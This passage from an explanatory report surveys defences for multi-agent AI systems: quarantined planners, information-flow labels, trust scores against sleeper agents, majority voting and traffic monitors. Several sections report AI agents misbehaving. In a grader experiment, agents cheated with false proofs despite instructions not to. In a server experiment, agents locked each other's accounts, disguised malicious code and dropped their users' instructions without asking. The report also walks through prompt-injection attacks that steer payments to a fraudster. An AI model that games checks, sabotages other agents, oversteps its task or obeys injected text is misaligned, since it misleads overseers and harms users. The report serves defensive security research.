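3. The quarantined model reads EMAIL1 and writes a summary, which the software stores as SUMMARY1.
4. The privileged model tells the software to send SUMMARY1 to the manager.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything.

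The pattern protects the plan but not the values used in it. Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the contract at the address in his last email." The quarantined model has to find the address, and a malicious email could make it return the attacker's. The privileged model would then follow the plan correctly but send the contract to the attacker.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, deals with this by also tracking where each value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". According to TechSpot, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a stripped-down version of Python, and a secure interpreter runs the program and does the tracking. When the program is about to send Bob's contract, the interpreter has traced the address to an email,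 so it can block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that simply permits email, where a fooled agent could still send out secrets in a plausible message. But it criticises the use of Python, because features such as flexible data types and error handling make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

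A greater limitation is that the plan can't depend on anything the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. If a user says "do the jobs on my to-do list", nobody can write the plan before reading the list.

### How FIDES lets a planner look

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft to handle more of these tasks. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. FIDES hides a piece of data from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted, so the planner can still see harmless parts of a tool's result.

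Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner can't finish its plan without knowing whether any email does. In Costa and colleagues' design, the planner asks a quarantined model for a true-or-false answer, and software prevents the model from producing anything else. The planner reads the answer and, if it is true, has the quarantined model put the date, time and participants into a second stored value, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. The answer came from untrusted emails, but a policy can make an exception for it because a single true or false is very unlikely to contain an injection.

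Unlike CaMeL's planner, this planner may also open a stored email and read all of it. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions from that point on.

An email can still fool the quarantined model into returning an empty summary or inventing a meeting. A company can require trusted values as well as a trusted plan, but then the agent could no longer create an event from the details in an email.

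### An account number from the web

Labels are useful in a network of agents because they can follow information through any number of messages. The basic rule is that anything made from untrusted material is untrusted. If T stands for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for the label of a combination, then

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

Here is how the rule applies when the finance office pays its software supplier:

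| Item | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Manager's own words | Trusted |
| Supplier's web page | Text from the open web | Untrusted |
| Researcher's summary | Request and web page | Untrusted |
| Validator's confirmation | Summary and a second website | Untrusted |
| Account in the company's records | Records that no agent can edit | Trusted |

Before the bank call, software checks that the decision to pay came from a trusted context and that the payee's account number is trusted. If the supervisor copies the account number from the researcher's summary into the order, the executor's software refuses the order. The validator's confirmation makes no difference, because combining two untrusted items can't produce a trusted one. The researcher's rewording of the page makes no difference either, however thorough, because software can work out a label from what the model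 read without examining what it wrote. Cohen and colleagues' filter for email worms, by contrast, looks for copied wording.

The payment can go ahead if the executor takes the account number from the company's records. The supervisor must also avoid reading the summary, since that would make its own context untrusted and fail the first check. It can pass on the fee as a stored number instead. The number is still untrusted, so the company might accept it up to the amount in the contract and ask the manager about anything higher. A false fee could then make the company overpay, but the money would go to the right supplier.

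Secrecy labels work in the opposite direction, because combining documents reduces the number of people who may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex's agent, which reads a message from Priya about quarterly sales and another from Marco, who isn't entitled to know the figures. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. The agent has permission to read both messages and to write to Marco, and no attacker is involved.

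Someone has to choose the initial labels for data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, and marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the test used it. A company doesn't know where attackers will write, so it would have to mark more data as untrusted and block more work, or risk missing an attack. Microsoft's version for GitHub marks files from public repositories as untrusted and those from private ones as trusted. This is a reasonable start, but employees also copy outside code into private repositories.

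Labels from another company's agent are even less reliable. FIDES relies on tools to report their labels honestly, so a dishonest supplier could mark a false invoice as trusted. A2A hides how a remote agent reached its answer, so the cautious choice is to treat everything that agent sends as untrusted.

### Security, completed tasks and approvals

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running on GPT-4o. The first results column counts successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark scored wrongly. The other columns give the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

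| Agent | Attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks stopped every attack in both designs. Hiding untrusted text without the checks let 21 attacks through, because the planner could choose to open the hidden text. With the checks on, FIDES lost much less work than the ordinary agent, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most of the tools. These tests didn't include the true-or-false answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most of the tasks.

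The policy was right to stop the agent in many of the failed banking tasks. These tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, which is what the policy is supposed to prevent. About 44% of the banking tasks required the agent to see untrusted data before it could choose its next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Better models recover some of the other losses. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with a weaker model. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better, but the checks don't depend on the model's ability.

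Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks from defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair, though, because real products often ask a person to approve every action that matters, and the score for an ordinary agent ignores all those interruptions. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed on AgentDojo and the tasks it completed without any. They also tested their own system, PRUDENTIA, which adds to FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the averages over five runs were:

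| Agent | Approvals on completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 | 24% |
| Ordinary, with labels | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals and completed 73% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 76%. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so if an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who vouches for a malicious email lets the attacker carry out all ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people always stop harmful actions, although they warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking.

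On a second benchmark, with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never needed to read what strangers had written.

Labels also don't capture what an outsider can learn by watching an agent's choices. If an agent orders more stock only when a confidential forecast is good, the supplier learns something about the forecast from the order, even though none of the forecast's text left the company. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would prevent this, but it would stop agents from doing almost anything visible after reading a secret.

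Some of this is now available in products, mostly as experiments. Microsoft puts the labels in spare fields of MCP messages so that older software can ignore them. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot has an experimental option that tracks labels and checks some of GitHub's tools. It does not yet check all of them, or the tools of other MCP servers. Microsoft's toolkit for building agents also includes a quarantined model. The company plans to work with MCP's developers on adding labels to the protocol.

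### How cheating spread through a shared library

FIDES and CaMeL assume the danger comes from outside text. A 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind shows what can happen without an outside attacker. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, six researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to see how they would collaborate, not to test for cheating. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, but they shared a bulletin board, direct messages and a library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for all the agents to study.

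In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems legitimately. One agent then found a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. Other agents, looking through the library for useful techniques, worked out the trick from the accepted files and copied it into their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get false proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems.

All the agents had instructions not to bypass the grader. About 9% ignored them, and another 5% refused to cheat at first but later changed their minds. Clark explains why in *Import AI 472*. Some saw that false proofs had passed and concluded that the threat of disqualification was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because each problem closed as soon as any agent solved it, so an agent could work for a long time on a real proof and lose to a quick fake. The library therefore spread both the method of cheating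 and the evidence that nobody was enforcing the rules.

Labels like those FIDES uses probably wouldn't have helped. The false proofs came from a legitimate member of the group that had read nothing hostile, and the grader had approved them, so the library would have seemed a trusted source. Separate libraries would at least have stopped agents from learning the trick from each other's files. They might not have prevented the cheating, since it also appeared in independent runs. Closing the official channels may not be enough either. Clark reports that in 2026, agents that identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI reused answers and techniques that others had posted online.

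### A thousand machines and one database

When Anthropic used AI agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in November 2026, it separated their computers much more thoroughly than their contexts. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox on its own virtual machine, with no internet access. An agent could reach the outside only through a gateway to the model, a shared store of program files and a shared database. Software checked each command and file edit in advance, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions later.

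The separate machines were partly a practical necessity. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one machine, memory, disk space or processing power ran out so often that more than half of the runs had to stop or restart. On separate machines, an agent that fills its disk or deletes its files doesn't harm the others.

But the agents still had to coordinate, so they used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database also held instructions. A mistaken note could therefore enter the context of any agent that looked it up, and the sandbox wouldn't stop it because the agents had to read the database to do their work. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that something harmful in a shared environment could affect many agents at once, even if they never exchange a message. That risk was probably greater in Anthropic's experiment because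 all the agents ran the same model.

A developer could restrict the database rather than remove it. For example, any agent could mark a task as finished, but only the lead could write instructions, and each helper would see only the notes on the statements it was working on. The lead would still be a weak point if it had to read all the agents' notes to write those instructions.

### What agents lose by working apart

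The obvious objection to keeping contexts apart is that people run agents in groups so that the agents can learn from each other. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. In its first attempts at the Fermat proof, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The project recovered after it moved to a platform that showed how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready for work. With the shared database, the later team finished in 28.7 hours instead of 11 days and used a third as many tokens. That team also had a newer model and some proved results from the first attempt, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the database.

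DeepMind's researchers make a different objection, that the open channels also exposed the cheating. Nobody asked the agents to police each other, but 24% of them refused to cheat and defended the rules. One audited the library and warned three others that the proofs were fake. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, and reported it on the public board and to the organisers. Agents that saw only their own work couldn't have done this. However, the protests didn't stop the cheating. No one read the complaints during the run, the agents had no way to remove a false proof, and 62% of them never noticed the problem.

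A few agents could audit the whole library while the others see only results relevant to their own problems. An auditor that reads false proofs may pick up the trick, so its permissions should let it report and quarantine files but not submit proofs.

How much agents gain from talking also depends on the task. Anderson cites an Anthropic test in which agents looked for security flaws in software. Relative to the amount of text they generated, a coordinated group found about as many flaws as agents that each searched a different section alone. Separation would probably do more harm on problems that require agents to combine discoveries from several places.

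Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has also found that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and less well as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This suggests fixed forms are less of a sacrifice than they seem, at least when a task has parts that a designer can specify in advance. Unexpected findings are harder to design a form for, and they may be what a research team most needs to share.

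### Finding what a bad source left behind

Removing a bad source doesn't remove what agents have already copied from it. The agent that discovered the flaw in DeepMind's grader saved it in its memory for future runs, and others wrote the method into their reference files. One agent that refused to cheat also recorded the flaw in its memory before it quit. Even if the researchers had deleted every false proof from the library, the agents could have produced new ones from their notes.

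The researcher's note of a false account number can spread in a similar way. The validator might include it in a summary of suppliers, and the supervisor might then create a purchasing agent that starts with that summary in its context. Searching for the account number would find the note, but might miss a later instruction to use "the supplier's new details".

Yang and colleagues warn that recovering from an attack takes more than stopping its spread. An operator also has to find everything derived from the bad source, revoke any authority passed along with it, repair the memories and files, and check that the system is safe again. Cancelling the purchasing agent's credential stops that agent from paying anyone, but leaves the summary in place for the next agent to read. Jing and colleagues also consider shared memory one reason that damage is much harder to undo in a group of agents than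 in a single agent.

The operator needs provenance records for this. Each time an agent writes something, software can record which agent wrote it and what was in its context. The operator can then follow the records from the fraudster's page to the note, the summary and the purchasing agent. Software has to make these records because an agent may not know which document influenced it, and a compromised agent may lie.

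Such records tend to flag too many documents as suspect. Suppose 1% of a company's documents are bad, and each new summary draws on five documents at random. The chance that a summary has at least one bad source is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If agents then write new summaries from five of those summaries, and repeat the step once more, the share with a bad source somewhere in their history rises to 22% and then 72%. Most of these may contain nothing false, but the operator can't tell which ones from the history alone. For the same reason, labels can end up marking nearly everything as untrusted.

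An operator can narrow the list by running a step again without the suspect document. If the summary comes out the same, the document probably didn't influence it, but a single repeat proves little because a model's output varies between runs. Costa and colleagues mention a related method that looks for the smallest part of the context that still produces a similar answer and uses only that part's labels. Both methods require extra computation for each item checked.

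Researchers rarely keep the records this requires. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty recorded everything the agents did, but only one of those made explicit which events depended on which. Without that information, an operator's safest choice is to restore every memory and file to its state before the attack. That loses all the legitimate work done since, and it is possible only if someone knows when the attack began.

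## The case for agents that judge one another

A company can restore the memories of its own agents, but not those of outside agents. The restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient can't inspect or restrict its suppliers' agents. If one of them promises delivery by six o'clock, the restaurant has to decide whether to believe it. It could ignore every claim it can't verify, but then it probably wouldn't get the ingredients it needs.

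When people deal with strangers, they rely mostly on reputation and scepticism. Researchers who want agents to do the same argue that nobody can write rules in advance for every message an agent might receive. Some train models to give each source the weight it deserves. Others score agents on their behaviour, or monitor the traffic between agents for signs that an attacker is steering one of them.

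### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between instructions from three levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The developer's instructions outranked the user's, which outranked anything in a tool's result. A model that has learned this ranking should ignore a web page that tells it to forward the user's emails.

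Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, extends the idea to other agents. When one Claude model directs others, it is their principal, so they should take its instructions. It should treat whatever they send back only as information. If the researcher's report tells the supervisor to pay today, the supervisor should note that the report contains this instruction, then decide what the finance manager would want. Claude also doesn't have to obey an agent that works for somebody else, and may treat it with suspicion if it is clearly hostile.

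The document also adjusts the standard of proof to the request. If part of a user's message claims to come from the company that built the product, Claude should give it only the trust it gives the user. But if the text asks Claude to be more careful, Claude can comply. This is sensible, because wrongly holding back a payment usually does less harm than wrongly sending one. An attacker could still exploit this rule to halt work, which is what CORBA does to a network of agents.

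A model can rank instructions only if it recognises them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently an instruction or data, because the same tool result can be plain information in one context and an implied order in another. For example, "The supplier's new account number is below" contains no request, but it works much like a command to an agent whose task is to pay the supplier.

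Networks can also have more levels of authority than a model has learned to handle. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and members, and a programming agent may take instructions from its developer, its user, a project file and several add-ons. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. One instruction might be to indent a program with tabs and another to use four spaces. Each had a number showing its rank, and the model had to obey the higher-ranking one. None of the instructions was a disguised attack. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of the tasks entirely right. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

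The scoring was strict, since a single wrong choice failed the whole task, and newer models may do better. Irrelevant details also affected the results, which is more troubling for security. When the researchers changed the rank numbers slightly but kept their order, GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16% of the programming tasks, though some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers also assumed that the ranks were genuine. An attacker who could attach a high rank to a message would get the model to obey it, so software outside the model has to verify where each message came from and assign its rank accordingly.

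Even with perfect ranking, the supervisor would still have to decide whether to believe a report, because treating the account number as information doesn't make it correct.

### Scores that fall faster than they rise

An agent that can't check a claim can at least look at the record of the agent that made it. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust, an algorithm for networks in which people download files from strangers' computers and some of the files are fakes. Each computer rates those it has downloaded from, and the network combines the ratings into one score per computer. A rating counts more if the rater has a high score, so the calculation repeats until the scores settle.

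Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, apply scores to language-model agents. Their target is the sleeper agent, which behaves well until a trigger appears and then turns malicious. DynaTrust keeps two running totals for each agent, α for good behaviour and β for bad. After each action that it checks, it updates them:

α_new = α + ωr

β_new = β + ωΨ(1 − r)

trust = α/(α + β)

Here r is 1 if the action was safe and 0 if it wasn't. The weight ω is larger for critical tasks, and the penalty Ψ is much greater than 1, so trust falls faster than it rises. If an agent's trust drops below 0.3, the system cuts it off and starts a replacement.

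Suppose ω is 1, Ψ is 10, and an agent has 20 safe actions and no unsafe ones. Its trust is 20/20 = 1. One unsafe action lowers this to 20/30, or 0.67, and the agent needs 70 more safe actions to reach 0.9. Five unsafe actions would instead lower it to 20/70, or 0.29, and the system would isolate the agent.

The weakness of this rule is that an agent with a long safe record can get away with more unsafe actions. With the same settings, an agent with 100 safe actions can commit 23 unsafe ones and remain in the network, so an attacker does better by waiting. In one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, a malicious agent that mixed attacks with normal work made its first attack by turn 7 and stayed in the network until turn 69. A designer could reduce this advantage by making old actions count for less. If both totals shrank by 10% before each update, two unsafe actions in a row would be enough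 to isolate any agent, whatever its history, but this would also isolate an honest agent that made two mistakes in a row.

DynaTrust therefore uses other checks alongside the score. A small model screens every instruction that one agent sends another. Unless the instruction is clearly harmless, a jury of highly trusted agents with relevant roles votes on it. DynaTrust weights each vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its stated confidence.

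Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks in four agent frameworks with five models, including GPT-4o. Some of the coding agents were sleepers. The table compares DynaTrust with a stricter rule that isolates an agent after one failed check.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | n/a |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
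| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Forgiving an occasional error let through slightly more attacks but saved nearly all of the legitimate work. Most of the protection came from the screening and the jury, which stopped 75% to 88% of attacks without the history. Adding the history raised the rate by 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the framework and the model.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious agents could take over a jury by supporting each other. Weighting votes by confidence probably makes this easier, since a malicious juror can always claim to be certain. The replacement agent starts with an empty memory, which helps if the old memory caused the problem. But if a web page caused it, the new agent may soon read the same page.

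Scores also depend on lasting identities, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Once a low score has consequences, attackers have a reason to manipulate scores. On Microsoft's platform, where unpopular agents lost access to tools, an attacker could have disabled an honest agent by smearing it, without breaking into it.

### When one agent vouches for another

In an open network, an agent often has to rely on somebody else's experience. Suppose agent A trusts B at 0.9, meaning that A expects B to be right 90% of the time, and B trusts C at 0.8. A simple way to estimate how far A should trust C is to multiply, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Trust calculated this way falls as the chain gets longer, to 0.59 after five links at 0.9 and 0.35 after ten. In the finance office, by contrast, the false account number seemed better confirmed with every agent that repeated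 it.

The product assumes that being good at a task and being good at judging others are the same thing. If B is a researcher, A probably arrived at 0.9 by checking prices that B had looked up. But to use B's opinion of C, A needs to know how well B judges other agents. B might find prices accurately and still believe every stranger that writes to it. The intermediary that collected a colleague's medical details on Microsoft's platform may have been good at its ordinary work.

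A can keep the two abilities apart. Let q be the chance that B's opinion of C is sound, and s the share of strangers that turn out to be reliable. A's trust in C is then

q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × s

If half of all strangers are reliable and B judges other agents as well as it does its own work, q is 0.9 and the result is 0.77. If B is a poor judge, with a q of 0.3, the result is 0.59, only a little higher than the 0.5 for a stranger. The simple product sets q to 0.9 and s to zero, so it also assumes that C always fails when B has misjudged it.

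EigenTrust makes the same assumption about ability when it gives more weight to raters that supply good files. An attacker can exploit this by sharing genuine files until its score is high, then giving top ratings to its accomplices. A system could keep separate scores for an agent's work and its ratings, but evidence about the ratings would take longer to collect, since a rating can be checked only after somebody has dealt with the rated agent.

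A second recommendation helps only if it adds new information. Suppose B and D each give A grounds to trust C at 0.72. If they formed their views separately, A might reason that both are wrong only 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 8% of the time, and raise its trust to 0.92. If D simply repeated what B had told it, A's trust should stay at 0.72.

### What a majority is worth

The restaurant's agent could also ask several agents and go with the majority. Computer scientists have studied votes among unreliable machines for over four decades. A member has a Byzantine fault if it may behave in any way, including telling different members different things. In the classical result, the honest members can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than one third of the group is faulty. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members, and Yang and colleagues use a group of seven with three malicious agents to illustrate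 when the guarantee no longer applies.

To see why, suppose the seven are voting on whether to make a payment. Two of them may never answer, so the group can wait for only five votes. Any two sets of five share at least three members. At most two of those are faulty, so at least one is honest and won't vote both for and against the payment. If three members may be faulty, the group can wait for only four votes, and two sets of four may share just one member. If that member is faulty, it can vote for the payment with one set and against it with the other.

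The guarantee is that the honest members reach the same decision, but that decision may be wrong. If all seven have read the same fraudulent web page, they will agree to pay the fraudster even though none is faulty. Yang and colleagues also describe research in which true statements led a group to a false conclusion, so checking each statement separately may not help.

How much a majority adds depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose five agents judge a message, and each is fooled 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are fooled is

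10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time. Five identical judges are all fooled by the same messages, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. The table shows how often the majority is wrong if the judges all give the same answer in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest.

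| Cases in which all judges answer alike | 5 judges | 15 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Half | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

If the judges answer alike half the time, adding more judges cannot push the error rate below 10%. An attacker can raise the error rate further by looking for messages that fool most judges. If each of five independent judges has a 60% chance of falling for a particular message, the majority falls for it 68% of the time, so a vote is less reliable than a single judge.

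Agents that run the same model seem to behave very much alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents received an open-ended request to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two projects. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different histories, but still less than among people.

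Choosing judges that run different models and giving them different sources to read should help, but it is hard to confirm that the judges are independent. Yang and colleagues warn that two compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look normal.

### Watching the traffic

A program that observes all the agents can look for patterns that no single agent would notice. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a graph, with the agents as points and their messages as the lines between them. After each round of conversation, software converts what every agent has said into lists of numbers. A graph neural network, a model that combines information from neighbouring points, then estimates the chance that each agent is compromised. The system stops suspected agents from sending messages in the next round, though they can still receive them.

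The detector learned from labelled recordings of attacks on small networks, but it also worked on larger ones. In a network of 65 agents, 51% were misbehaving after three rounds without the detector and 12% with it. It was less reliable against attacks that misused agents' tools. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, such attacks spread further with the detector than without it in all four network shapes tested, for example from 17% to 25% of agents in a star. Wang and colleagues also point out that the detector can't prevent the first infections, because it can act only after an agent has misbehaved.

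Later systems don't need labelled attacks. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns what normal conversations look like and flags departures from them. XG-Guard, the system in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also works without labels, and on some attacks it performs about as well as detectors trained with them.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, object that cutting off an agent comes too late to recover a leaked password, and that it can wreck the group's work if the agent has a central role. SAIGuard checks each message before delivery. It uses a small neural network to estimate how the message would change the agents over the next few rounds, then tries to reconstruct the resulting state. Because it has trained only on normal traffic, its reconstruction should be poor when something unusual is going on. It raises an alarm if the error exceeds

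median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The threshold depends on the median error on normal traffic and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of those errors from the median. If the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.2, the threshold is about 1.9. The system blocks a suspicious message from outside. If an attacker may have altered a message between two honest agents, the system asks the sender to write it again, so no agent has to leave the group.

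Shi and colleagues compared the systems on networks of eight agents, averaging over four kinds of attack:

| Detector | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

Most of SAIGuard's lead comes from attacks that plant false material in an agent's memory, which succeeded 3% of the time against SAIGuard and 39% against XG-Guard. SAIGuard can stop the material before an agent reads it, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of acting early.

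Detectors that look for unusual messages are worse at catching lies that look ordinary, such as a report with one wrong account number. These detectors may also silence the wrong agents. When agents in Google DeepMind's experiment began warning each other about fake proofs, their messages were probably among the most unusual on the board.

### Too much trust and too little

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments also tested how well its models judge other agents without help. In one, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts described parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that a scout might lie. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about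 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

This was a fairly easy version of the problem, because there was only one liar and the three honest scouts could contradict it. Two liars would have been much harder to catch if they told the same story, as the false auditors on Microsoft's platform did. A real liar might also tell the truth until a decision was important enough to lie about. The results show that some models are too trusting even when they have evidence of lying, but not how the better models would cope with an organised deception.

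A second experiment tested whether agents would listen to a group member who knew something the others didn't. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying a property. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were divided among them. Suppose everyone knows that a candidate has excellent references, but each agent also knows of a different serious failure in the candidate's last job. The group will choose well only if its members mention these failures and believe each other.

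A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Those other groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. The score doesn't distinguish between cases where an agent kept a fact to itself and cases where the others ignored it. The two failures would need different remedies, since an agent that keeps quiet needs to learn to speak up, which has little to do with trust.

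Anthropic concludes that no "simple dial" can fix both problems, because a more sceptical agent would catch more liars but also dismiss more lone witnesses. That is true of an agent that becomes more suspicious of everyone. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can also get better at telling good evidence from bad. This gives some support to the case for discerning agents, although both tests covered only Anthropic's models.

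The third experiment shows that unwarranted suspicion can lead agents to attack one another. Anthropic gave three agents, all running the same model, access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon decided that somebody was sabotaging their work, and they fought back. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

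Some agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders. They apologised in the notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. More capable models weren't always gentler, and the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the conflict with a speed contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result, which ended the fighting, but they abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users first.

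The agents were right that something was undoing their work and wrong only about the motive. The experiment also made conflict almost inevitable by giving three agents incompatible orders and enough access to lock each other out. Limiting each agent to its own copy of the program would have prevented most of the damage without improving anyone's judgement. In more realistic settings, though, conflicting orders may come from different companies, and nobody may be able to separate the agents.

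Anthropic points out that people don't rely on individual judgement alone either. Courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and a trader who cheats loses future business. These arrangements penalise deception and give others a chance to correct mistakes, even though they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. Agents have few equivalents so far, and researchers have hardly begun to test them among strangers. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the same members from start to finish, and the other two let agents create new members only under a single administrator.

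## The case for checking outputs before anyone acts on them

The restaurant's agent may never find out whether a supplier's agent is honest, but it can hold back the payment until the ingredient arrives. Supporters of checking outputs want the strongest safeguard just before anyone acts on an output. A false account number does little damage until the bank sends money to it. A check just before the transfer works the same way whether a fraudster planted the number or a model misread a digit.

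Sometimes a program acts on the output and sometimes a person does, and the two need different kinds of check.

### Output as untrusted input

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, explains in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* why software shouldn't trust a model's output. Anyone who can write part of a model's input can influence its output, so a program that accepts the output unchecked gives that person indirect access to the program. A browser may run a script hidden in a model's answer, and a database may carry out a command to delete its tables. A build system, which turns source code into finished software, may install a package whose name the model made up, and an attacker may have registered that name. In a scenario involving a second model, a chatbot passes its answer straight to an extension with administrative functions, which then shuts down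 for maintenance.

Most of the remedies are older than language models. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and checking whatever it sends. For databases, that means using parameterised queries, which David C describes as the proper fix for SQL injection. They let the database keep commands and data apart even though the model can't. This doesn't work when the recipient is another agent, because an agent has no input that it treats only as data.

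According to SC Media, OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first and improper output handling last. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list for agents, which has a related entry called unexpected code execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as agents generating or running unsafe code without proper isolation or review.

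### From schema checks to staged release

The simplest check is a schema check, which confirms that an output has the right form. It would reject a payment order that has a sentence in place of the account number, but not one that has a fraudster's account number. Catching the fraud requires comparing the account number with the company's own records.

Tests run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. They catch honest mistakes better than attacks, because malicious code can pass every test while also doing something extra. Developers can also run the code in a sandbox first, away from passwords and the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

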